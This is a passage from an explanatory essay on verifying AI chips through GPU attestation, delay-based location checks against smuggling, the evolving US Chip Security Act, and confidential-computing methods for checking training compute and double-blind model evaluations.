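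The customer still has to read the token carefully. In a sample token from Intel, every GPU check succeeds, but the CPU's status is "OutOfDate", with six security advisories listed. A program that checked only the overall GPU result would send its secrets to a machine with known security problems. If NVIDIA's remote service is down, Intel issues no combined token. Intel can now run NVIDIA's checks locally instead, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation status.

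A valid CPU quote and a valid GPU report might also come from different machines, so the verifier needs a link between them. CENSUS had to build its own because Intel's combined service did not work on Google's cloud in April 2025. Its server put the hash of its own certificate into the CPU quote. The client then requested the GPU result over a connection secured with that certificate, so it knew the result came from the virtual machine it had just checked. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU report inside the CPU quote, so that one signature covers both. Both methods rely on software in the virtual machine to collect the report from the GPU that is actually attached.

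The CPU quote therefore has to show that this software, including the NVIDIA driver, is unaltered. The CPU measures the initial contents of the virtual machine, and each piece of software must then check the next one before starting it. In October 2025, ANSSI judged it impossible to check this whole sequence on any cloud company's confidential virtual machines, partly because providers supplied start-up firmware that customers often could not inspect. Customers could fix these problems on dedicated servers, but only with expert engineering.

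### What a valid report supports

Suppose a data centre sends a government inspector the GPU results in Intel's sample, and the inspector finds that every signature is valid. The results describe a Blackwell GPU with driver version 590.48.01, secure boot on and debugging off. The table shows what the inspector can conclude, assuming nobody has stolen the keys involved.

| Question | Does the GPU report answer it? | Reason |
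|---|---|---|
| Did NVIDIA make this chip? | Yes | Its certificates lead to NVIDIA's root |
| Is it the same chip that reported last month? | Yes | Each chip has a unique identity |
| Which firmware is it running? | Yes | The hashes match a named release |
| Is it in CC mode? | Yes | The measurements cover its configuration |
| Is the driver on the CPU unaltered? | No | Only CPU evidence can cover the driver |
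| Where is the chip? | No | Nothing in the report depends on location |
| Who owns it? | No | The certificates identify the chip and its maker |
| What did it compute yesterday? | No | The report has no record of past work |
| How many other chips does the operator have? | No | Each report covers one chip |

*EnclaveX* and *C8s*, a 2026 design for clusters of confidential machines, both state that attestation confirms that the GPU is in confidential computing (CC) mode. NVIDIA's list of attestation results has no separate entry for CC mode, so the confirmation presumably comes from the configuration measurements. In CENSUS's test, the server checked separately whether CC mode was on and whether the GPU was in developer mode.

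For export controls, the most important omission from a GPU's attestation is the chip's location. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen would produce the same measurements in both places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the same problem for confidential virtual machines, where an operator with physical access can move certified work to hardware in an uncontrolled place and the verifier cannot detect this cryptographically. NVIDIA's remote service receives an IP address, but an operator can route its traffic through another country.

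The attestation report also doesn't identify a GPU's current owner. NVIDIA's sales records might link the chip's identity to its first buyer, but the report stays the same if the chip is later resold or stolen.

A clean report also gives almost no evidence of how the GPU was used earlier. The operator could have run a forbidden training job with CC mode off, then switched the mode on and reset the GPU before the inspector's challenge arrived. Yeluri and colleagues note that a customer's policy can require attestation periodically as well as at launch. Frequent checks would leave less time for hidden work, but each would still describe only one moment, and even then the GPU report does not identify the customer's program. The CPU quote can help identify it if the inspector knows the software's expected hash.

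A hundred valid reports with different identities show that at least a hundred chips exist, but there could be more, because a chip that never answers a challenge produces no report. To notice missing chips, a government needs an inventory from another source, such as sales records or a physical count.

### Why everything rests on the chip maker

NVIDIA issues the certificates, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and answers the revocation queries. For customers of its remote service, it also decides whether the chip passes. In the standard vocabulary for attestation, several of these are separate roles that different organisations could fill. *C8s*, for example, uses the name "Endorser" for the manufacturer, which vouches for the hardware through its certificates.

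Each of these jobs gives NVIDIA, or anyone who steals its keys or forces it to cooperate, a way to produce a false result. NVIDIA could certify a key that belongs to an ordinary program, which could then pass as a GPU. It could sign firmware with a hidden back door and publish the matching hashes, so that every chip running the firmware would pass the check. It could also revoke the certificates of sound chips to make a rival country appear to be breaking an agreement. NVIDIA has strong commercial reasons not to do any of this, since discovery would ruin a product that depends on customers' trust, but rival states negotiating a treaty would also have to consider what a government might order the company to do.

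Intel has comparable power over the CPU half. CENSUS points out that Intel holds the private keys that certify its processors' attestation keys, so it could certify new attestation keys. CENSUS advises customers to check the measurements themselves rather than rely only on an attestation service's verdict.

ANSSI is the cybersecurity agency of France, which makes none of these chips. Its threat analysis includes attackers who can copy keys at the factory or coerce a supplier, and it notes that confidential computing's threat model explicitly excludes them, even when they are states. ANSSI also found that none of the leading CPU platforms, from AMD, Arm and Intel, had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme in which independent laboratories test security products. No test profile existed for this kind of remote execution. ANSSI advises users with highly sensitive data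 to consider whether they can trust the whole supply chain.

If China wanted to check American data centres with NVIDIA's attestation, it would have to believe that NVIDIA kept no copies of the device keys, that it certifies only real chips, and that the silicon matches the design. NVIDIA's assurance that no software can read the fused key covers the finished chip, but not what happened at the factory. China would also have to believe that the closed firmware takes accurate measurements and that the US government has not ordered any exceptions. The United States would find it easier to check NVIDIA chips in China, because NVIDIA is subject to American law.

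### What openness and independence could change

Open firmware would let foreign experts search for back doors. It would help more if they could also turn the published source code into exactly the file that runs on the chip (a reproducible build). A government could then calculate the expected hash itself instead of accepting NVIDIA's. CENSUS reproduced one part of Intel's system, the program that signs CPU quotes, and its build matched the version Intel had signed. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates confidential virtual machines, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it.

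The chip industry has begun to publish designs for the lowest layer, the root of trust. *Caliptra* (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) describes a root of trust for data-centre chips, including GPUs, with a public specification, hardware design and firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. Version 2.1 expands it into a complete security subsystem with cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025).

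Publishing a hardware design does not prove that a factory followed it, and inspecting a finished chip may destroy it. Open code also cannot show whether someone copied a key during manufacture. A maker with fully open firmware could still issue a certificate for a chip that does not exist.

A treaty body with its own independent verifier could run the comparison on its own machines, set its own rules on acceptable versions and keep its queries away from NVIDIA's remote service. It could also store every manifest it received and notice if NVIDIA later changed one. But it would still be checking signatures that lead to NVIDIA's root. Intel Trust Authority has the same limit, because Intel runs the service but the evidence about the GPU still depends on NVIDIA.

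Replacing that root is much harder. CNCF (2025), an industry foundation for cloud software, has asked whether businesses could keep the security features of Intel and AMD processors while partly separating them from the makers' roots of trust. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a method that does not use the maker's keys. The method identifies an individual GPU by small differences in its memory timing and separately checks the GPU's location. An inspector might use such a fingerprint to recognise a chip without NVIDIA's help, but would still need signed measurements to learn which firmware the chip was running.

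## The case for using shipped features to check where chips are

A GPU's signed report does not include its location, but the time the report takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Beijing. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne based a proposal on this limit in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. A trusted server would send the chip a challenge, the chip would sign a reply with a key its owner cannot read, and the server would time the exchange.

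Supporters of this approach want to know only whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't be. Checking this requires a chip that can prove its identity to a distant server, but not the customer's data, a record of past work or encrypted memory. NVIDIA already sells such chips, so location checks could start with software or firmware updates, years before any purpose-built hardware was ready.

The idea has political support in the United States, where the sponsors of the Chip Security Act want the Commerce Department to require some form of check on exported AI chips.

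### How delay limits distance

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so each millisecond of total delay allows at most 150 km between the server and the chip. If a reply arrives after 6 ms, the chip is within 900 km of the server.

Most internet traffic travels through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If a signal travels by fibre all the way, a 6 ms round trip limits the distance to about 600 km. A cautious verifier would still use 900 km, because a smuggler could rent or build a microwave link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light in empty space.

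The table gives the shortest possible reply times for a server in Singapore, calculated from straight-line distances. Cables take longer routes, so real replies are slower.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Shortest reply at light speed | Shortest reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Sanya, on Hainan island | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms | 26 ms |
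| Beijing | 4,500 km | 30 ms | 45 ms |

A chip in Beijing could not reply to the Singapore server in under about 30 ms, whatever equipment its owner bought. But a verifier looking for chips smuggled into China should base the time limit on the nearest plausible site. Sanya is one of the closest Chinese cities to Singapore, and only a reply in less than 13 ms would rule out a data centre there.

A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, so the test can raise false alarms. A chip in Singapore might take 40 ms to answer because the network is congested, the machine is busy or the traffic takes a roundabout route. Its owner could also delay the reply on purpose. However, the owner of a chip in Beijing cannot make the signal arrive sooner, so a chip that is too far away cannot pass the test as long as its key is still secret.

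This is much better than checking an internet address, which an operator can disguise by routing traffic through another country. With a timed challenge, a relay in Singapore has to forward the message to a chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least 17 ms. The nonce in each challenge prevents the operator from preparing the answer in advance.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* explains that AI chips need a delay-based location method instead of satellite positioning. GeoComply sells location-verification services, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but there are good technical reasons for it. Data-centre GPUs have no satellite receiver, satellite signals are weak indoors, and an owner who controls the building could feed a receiver false signals.

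### Signing takes time too

The calculation so far assumes that the chip replies instantly. In practice, it has to receive the challenge through the host computer, compute a signature and send that back. The server measures only the total time, and any unexplained part of it might be time the signal spent travelling.

Suppose a signal takes 1 ms to travel from the server to a chip in Singapore and back, and the chip takes 20 ms to sign its reply. The reply arrives after 21 ms. A verifier that doesn't know the signing time has to allow for the chip being anywhere within a radius of 21 × 150 = 3,150 km, which includes Shenzhen. Each millisecond of unknown signing time adds 150 km to the radius.

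The verifier can recover some precision if it knows how fast the chip is able to sign. The limit on the distance *d* is then

*d* ≤ *c*(*T* − *s*) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, *T* is the measured time and *s* is the shortest time in which the chip could have signed. If no chip of this model can sign in less than 18 ms, the verifier subtracts 18 from 21 and has 3 ms left, which puts the chip within 450 km.

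A verifier should subtract the shortest possible signing time, not the average. If the average is 20 ms but an owner can get the chip to sign in 10 ms, by cooling it well or giving it no other work, a verifier that subtracts 20 ms will underestimate the signal's round-trip travel time by 10 ms. The chip could then be 1,500 km farther away than the verifier calculates.

A better solution is to leave signing, the slow step, out of the timed exchange. The chip and the server could first use attestation to agree on a shared secret. The server would then send its random number, and the chip would reply with a short code computed from the number and the secret. Computing this code is much faster than producing a signature. The chip could sign a record of the exchange afterwards, when speed no longer matters. This would probably require new firmware on current GPUs, but not new silicon.

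The server's location has to be certain, because the method measures only the chip's distance from the server. The Chip Security Act calls such a machine a "trusted landmark server". The server can time the whole exchange with its own clock, so it does not need to synchronise with the chip. Replies to several landmark servers narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside the circle around each one.

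Geography makes the method much less useful in some places. Hanoi is only about 320 km from Nanning, a large city in southern China, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 2 ms to show that a chip was not in Nanning. Network delays and signing the reply could easily take that long. Extra landmarks would help only if one was very close to the chip.

### Why a rough answer could be enough

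A 900 km circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and a large part of Sumatra, so even a quick reply cannot show that a chip is in the right country, let alone in the building named on its export licence. But American export controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips out of China, and the circle is small enough to show that a chip is not there.

Suppose an exporter has sent 10,000 GPUs to a data centre in Malaysia, and the Commerce Department has a list of their identities. A nearby landmark challenges each one every day. On a normal day, 9,900 chips answer quickly and 100 answer slowly or not at all. Most of those 100 will be broken, switched off or waiting for repair. An inspector can ask to see them instead of counting all 10,000. A chip that has not answered for two months deserves more attention than one that missed a single day.

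Daily checks are frequent enough, because removing a server, shipping it to China and bringing it back would normally take longer than a day. A chip that moves permanently will fail every later check.

Cryptographic checks would also expose dummy servers that an inspector reading labels might miss. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the bill, describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. A dummy has no secret key from NVIDIA, so it could not sign a challenge even if it carried a genuine label.

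The opening section of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* adds an economic argument, suggesting that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. At present, a government that fears chips will be diverted through a country can refuse export licences or limit how many chips can be sold there. If it could confirm that the chips were staying where they should, it might approve more sales. This could make location checks attractive to honest buyers in countries such as Malaysia, although none of the versions of the bill discussed here guarantees them looser rules.

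These are good reasons to expect location checks to make smuggling harder, but the checks would be enough to catch smuggling only if three conditions hold. The government needs a complete list of exported chips. It also has to follow up on chips that don't respond, which requires inspectors and access. Finally, smugglers must be unable to extract a chip's key. With the key, they could use a small computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the response times would be consistent with a chip in Singapore.

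Location checks also don't stop someone in China from using chips in another country over the internet. The US government is treating remote access as a separate problem. NVIDIA says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide, and the defence bill now before Congress would require licences for such access, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

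### What NVIDIA already runs

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is the closest thing to a working version of the proposal. Reuters reported at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA has since made the service generally available for free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs.

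NVIDIA presents the service mainly as a maintenance tool. Large data centres contain thousands of GPUs that can overheat, lose network connections or run mismatched software, and operators want to find these faults before a job fails. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. The agent collects information about the GPUs, the host and the network and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, tested the service before its general release.

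The agent is open source, so a customer can read the code and check what it collects. The agent can also write a sample of its output to a local file for inspection. NVIDIA says the agent is read-only and cannot change the host's configuration. A separate concern is that the collected data might reveal something about a customer's work.

The part of Fleet Intelligence most relevant to smuggling is the integrity check, which runs daily or at the customer's request. The agent sends each GPU's attestation report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence. A customer who edited the agent could make it misreport a temperature but not forge a GPU's signature.

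The integrity check is available for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not for Hopper. The service can monitor a Hopper GPU's health but does not offer the cryptographic proof of identity that location verification needs. H100s can produce attestation reports, so the gap is in the service rather than the chip's basic abilities. The gap is still significant because Hopper chips are already in data centres around the world and smugglers may accept an older model.

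NVIDIA's technical introduction to the service does not explain how the service determines location, and it does not mention measuring delay. It describes "compute zones", which group machines that the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but a verifier that does not trust the customer cannot rely on a label in the customer's account.

If NVIDIA does use delay, the server has to time a reply that only the GPU could have produced. Otherwise, the agent could answer a quick ping from an ordinary computer in Singapore, then collect the signed GPU report from a machine in Shenzhen and send it separately. The ping would locate the computer running the agent, and the report would prove that the GPU was genuine, but neither would show that the computer and the GPU were in the same place.

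NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States must use this tool in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The company will also continue to visit customers' sites itself after delivery.

The announcement is good evidence that NVIDIA considers remote checks practical on hardware it has already sold. NVIDIA had also privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, that tracking was feasible, according to a report summarised by Newsroom America. But the announcement does not show that the checks catch smugglers, and NVIDIA has not published a test of how often the service detects moved chips or attempts to fake their location.

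Coverage is also incomplete. NVIDIA does not say how many of the 100,000 or more GPUs in the service are Hopper chips without attestation. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, so it would not directly reach a trading company that buys servers and resells them before anyone installs the agent. The useful signal would be those chips' absence from the system, and someone would have to compare the enrolled chips with sales records to notice it.

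### How the Chip Security Act changed

NVIDIA can decide which customers must use its service, and it can change that decision. A law would apply to other chip makers too and would let the government set the standard. Four Republicans and four Democrats, including Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025.

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require exporters to equip advanced chips with mechanisms that "implement location verification". It did not list any acceptable mechanisms. The bill also required exporters to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that someone had moved a chip, diverted it to another user or tampered with it.

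The original bill also required Commerce to study, within a year, mechanisms beyond location checks, including workload verification and ways to change how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally. If the department found any appropriate, it then had two years to make them compulsory.

By July 2025 the sponsors were considering a much softer version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft with the edits still visible, moved the main deadline from 180 days to one year and listed examples of what would count as a chip security mechanism:

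- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certification by a company with headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips and keeps them under secure control
- timed pings to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location with significant confidence.

The same draft added that the act should not be read as directing Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip working outside a set area) or location hardware. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), an August discussion draft for that year's defence bill, kept the four options and the one-year deadline but no longer listed workload verification among the subjects for study.

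The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited the Trump administration's technical help and feedback from industry, and described the bill as a way of "scaling up best security practices". The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that if the United States is going to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military.

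The committee's version also changed what a mechanism has to verify. The 2025 texts required location verification. The new one required reliable verification of whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", according to passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). This suits delay-based methods well, because they are much better at showing that a chip is not in China than at showing exactly where it is.

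Checking location this way is also cheap for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to write rules, process licences and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate includes little about the cost to exporters, because budget rules do not count new licence conditions as a mandate on business.

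In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a further version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the fiscal year 2027 defence bill. It added intermediate deadlines. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it recommended, 270 days to propose rules, and a year to issue the final rule and bring the requirement into force. Commerce would have two years to assess possible improvements, and up to two more years after that assessment to require them.

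| Version | What counts as a mechanism | Deadline for the first requirement | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Any that carries out location verification | 180 days | Study within 1 year, then compulsory within 2 more if appropriate |
| July and August 2025 drafts | Audits, company certification, pings or other methods | 1 year | Compulsory within 2 years of the study |
| March 2026 committee bill | A choice that includes audits and pings | 1 year | Study within 2 years, then optional |
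| June 2026 amendment | Audits, company certification, pings, other methods or a combination | 1 year, after a report at 210 days and draft rules at 270 | Study within 2 years, then optional |

Several changes in the June amendment give Commerce more discretion to limit the requirement. It applies only as far as it is consistent with the department's own recommendations, so a cautious report could lead to a weak rule. The department could also waive the requirement if it found an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

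A smaller change in wording could matter more for detection. The committee's bill required the final rule to make companies report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip was still where it was allowed to be. Under the June text, the rule "may" include this duty. Delay-based checks provide mostly this kind of evidence, since a smuggled chip will usually respond slowly or not at all. If companies don't have to report those failures, BIS may never learn of them.

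The June text of the bill says that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. It also leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. The department therefore could not use this section as the basis for ordering a kill switch, but the section would not prohibit such an order under other powers. Supporters sometimes overstate these safeguards. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, says that the bill explicitly forbids back doors, kill switches and spyware.

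### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. The narrow vote therefore does not show that support for chip checks had collapsed since the committee's 42–0 vote.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of the defence bill that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote that week. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reporting, names the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control measures in the bill. The House Rules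 Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, and the bill still needed final votes in both chambers before it could become law.

The June amendment is the sponsors' proposal, not the negotiated text, so the final mechanisms and deadlines may differ from those in the table. If Congress kept the June schedule and the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the first report would be due in late July 2027 and the proposed rules in late September. The requirement would take effect by the end of 2027, and improvements could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

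Rehman, who writes as a concerned reader without legal training, considers these periods far too long given the pace of AI. They are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence without waiting for a law suggests that at least part of the industry could be ready well before the deadline. But BIS would have to write rules that work for several chip makers and in countries whose privacy laws restrict sending data abroad, which is harder than turning on one company's software.

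### Which of these checks need a TEE

The June text of the bill confusingly refers to "periodic attestations" by companies, meaning statements that all their chips are accounted for. These are unrelated to attestation by a chip, and a company could make them using a spreadsheet.

| Permitted check | Does it need a TEE? | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | No | Inspectors who can enter the site and recognise a real chip |
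| Company certification | No | The company's honesty and its control of the site |
| Timed ping | Not a full one | A secret key in the chip, trustworthy firmware and a landmark server |
| Other methods | Depends on the method | Commerce's judgement that the method works |

On-site audits are the oldest method and work on any chip, including Hopper GPUs and chips from makers with no attestation service. But an operator with advance notice could borrow or move chips before the inspectors arrive, and Rehman points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Chip attestation would strengthen audits by exposing dummy chips, but the bill does not require auditors to use it.

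Company certification could suit a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centre abroad. Such a provider has a lot to lose by lying and already controls who enters the building. The June text extends this option to other organisations that Commerce judges reliable, even if they have no American parent. That could help trustworthy foreign companies, but a certificate from a company under suspicion would be almost worthless.

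Timed pings are the only listed option that depends on security hardware in the chip, and they need only part of it. The chip needs a key that the owner can't copy, and secure boot to prevent altered firmware from misusing that key. It does not need a confidential virtual machine, encrypted links or a protected area of memory for the customer's work. So a location check could in principle run on a GPU with CC mode off, which would avoid most of the disruption of making every customer adopt confidential computing.

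Commerce could therefore satisfy the June text without using a TEE. The text also allows the requirements to vary by region and by party according to the risk of diversion. For example, an American cloud company in Malaysia might only have to certify its chips, while a little-known neocloud nearby might have to answer timed pings and accept surprise visits.

The same text lets Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling or transferring the chips. Rehman argues that keeping this record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty. A more immediate reason is that audits, certificates and pings all start from a list of the chips that ought to be there, and the June text would let Commerce require these checks without ever compiling such a list.

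## The case for using confidential computing to check what chips compute

A chip can pass every location check and still train a model that breaks a law or a treaty. Some rules already depend on what chips compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on the figures that developers report in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

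An inspector could determine what a developer's chips compute by reading the developer's code, data and training records. But no leading developer would willingly show these to a rival state, and many would hesitate to show them to their own government. Supporters of workload verification think confidential computing offers a solution. The inspector's program examines the confidential material inside a TEE and releases only its result.

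*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, start it in a TEE, check that it is the right program and send it their balances. The program outputs the name of the richer one, deletes the numbers and shuts down. The TEE hides each millionaire's balance from the other, whereas the hospital used one to hide its data from the cloud company.

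*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways for states to verify an agreement. One is checks built into AI chips, and the others range from power meters to whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, because the other methods rely on inferring it from outside. They also expect attackers to be able to break the security of current chips, so they support the approach more than today's products.

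### How the check works

The government and the developer would follow roughly these steps:

1. They agree on a checking program, and each side reads its source code. The developer looks for any way the program could leak its secrets. The government looks for any way the developer could choose the answer.
2. Each side builds the program from the source code and computes its hash. If the build is reproducible, both get the same value.
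3. One side starts the program in a TEE. The software creates a fresh pair of keys, and the hardware signs a report containing the program's hash, the new public key and a nonce.
4. Both sides check the report. If the hash matches, the developer sends its secrets over an encrypted connection tied to the new public key, so only the agreed program can read them.
5. The program runs and signs its answer.
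6. The TEE erases the secrets and shuts down.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the general form as *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). For a limit on training, *f* is the checking program, *x* is the limit, *s* is the developer's secret records and *r* is the yes-or-no answer. The signed document contains the hash of *f* and a hash of *x* and *r*. A government should also ask for a hash of *s*. Otherwise, a developer could submit one set of records for a question about a training run's size and another for a question about its data.

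Attestation shows that the agreed program ran and produced the answer, but not that the developer's records were true, so the answer can still be wrong even when the program runs correctly.

### Checking a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

Suppose a developer states that it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens (fragments of words). A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token. That gives 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. The program could do this calculation instantly, but the parameter and token counts both come from the developer.

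The hardware gives a second estimate. Suppose the developer used 20,000 H100s for 87 days. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumes that an H100 can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> a day. At full speed, these chips could have performed 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is over the limit.

Chips never train at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The developer's figures imply that the chips ran at a plausible 40 per cent of their top speed, but the run would have broken the limit at anything above 67 per cent. Baker and colleagues estimate that chips can run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, so the government needs evidence of how fast these chips ran. The government would not need this evidence if the run had lasted only 57 days, because 20,000 H100s cannot reach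 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time even at full speed.

The most direct evidence would be a signed count of operations from each chip. An H100 already has counters, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner, because they were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware. Full CC mode also turns them off. New firmware might provide a protected count, but nobody has demonstrated one suitable for enforcing a treaty.

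| Input | Who supplies it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Developer | The developer describes a smaller model than the one it trained |
| Amount of training data | Developer | The developer leaves out some data or repeated passes over it |
| Starting weights | Developer | The developer starts from a trained model and reports only the last part of its training |
| Chips used and for how long | Operator | The operator leaves out some chips or hours |
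| Operations per chip | The chip's counter | The owner tampers with the counter, or the chip maker signs firmware that miscounts |
| Top speed of the chip | Chip maker | The chip maker understates it to help a developer |

The program can check some of these inputs itself. For example, it can count the parameters in the final weights.

Starting weights are harder to check. A developer could split a forbidden run of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations into two equal parts and start the second from the first part's final weights, and each part would pass. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights, generated by a known method from a short seed so that the verifier can regenerate them. A developer that wanted to build on an existing model would then have to count the operations already used to train it towards the new run's total.

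The two sides also have to agree on what counts as an operation. Training software often recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them, so the chips perform more operations than the rule of thumb predicts. A government that counted these extra operations might accuse an honest developer of cheating.

A verification program cannot count the work done on chips that never report to it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an AI agreement to fail as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

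### Trials on finished models

Trials so far have checked an easier kind of claim, about how a finished model performs on a test. The checking program gives the model the questions and collects the answers itself, so it does not need records of past work.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot ran on an H100 rented on Microsoft's Azure cloud and attached to an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of the CAMEL-bio biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests, so no real secrets were at risk.

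Each organisation kept its asset on its own server and offered the other a mock version, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, then submitted it with rules on how the code could use the real assets. Staff at both organisations read and approved the code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, then moved the model and the questions into the TEE, ran the evaluation, sent the result to the researcher and shut the TEE down.

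Both organisations could read all the code, but neither had to see the other's data. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even though everyone was on the same call and the test had only five questions and nothing at stake. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving. Participants asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

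Others took up the idea over the next two years. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running safety benchmarks in TEEs so that users as well as auditors could check the results. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The agreement is meant to inform voluntary standards, not enforcement.

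The first trial with real secrets on both sides followed in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini model on questions Google could not see. Google wanted to show that it had not trained the model on the test, and the evaluators wanted to keep their questions usable for future models. AVERI, an independent research institute for AI auditing, ran one evaluation with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore.

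| | 2024 pilot | 2026 trial with AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret weights |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | AILuminate prompts that no model had processed |
| Hardware | One H100 with AMD SEV-SNP, on Azure | One H100 with Intel TDX, on Google Cloud |
| Code | Both sides could read all of it | Some of Google's code stayed hidden |
| Attestation services | NVIDIA and Microsoft | Google, with NVIDIA's software for the GPU |

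OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot missed its central goal, because neither side used the TEE to protect a real secret. The 2026 trials met that goal but also showed how hard it is to inspect a company's code.

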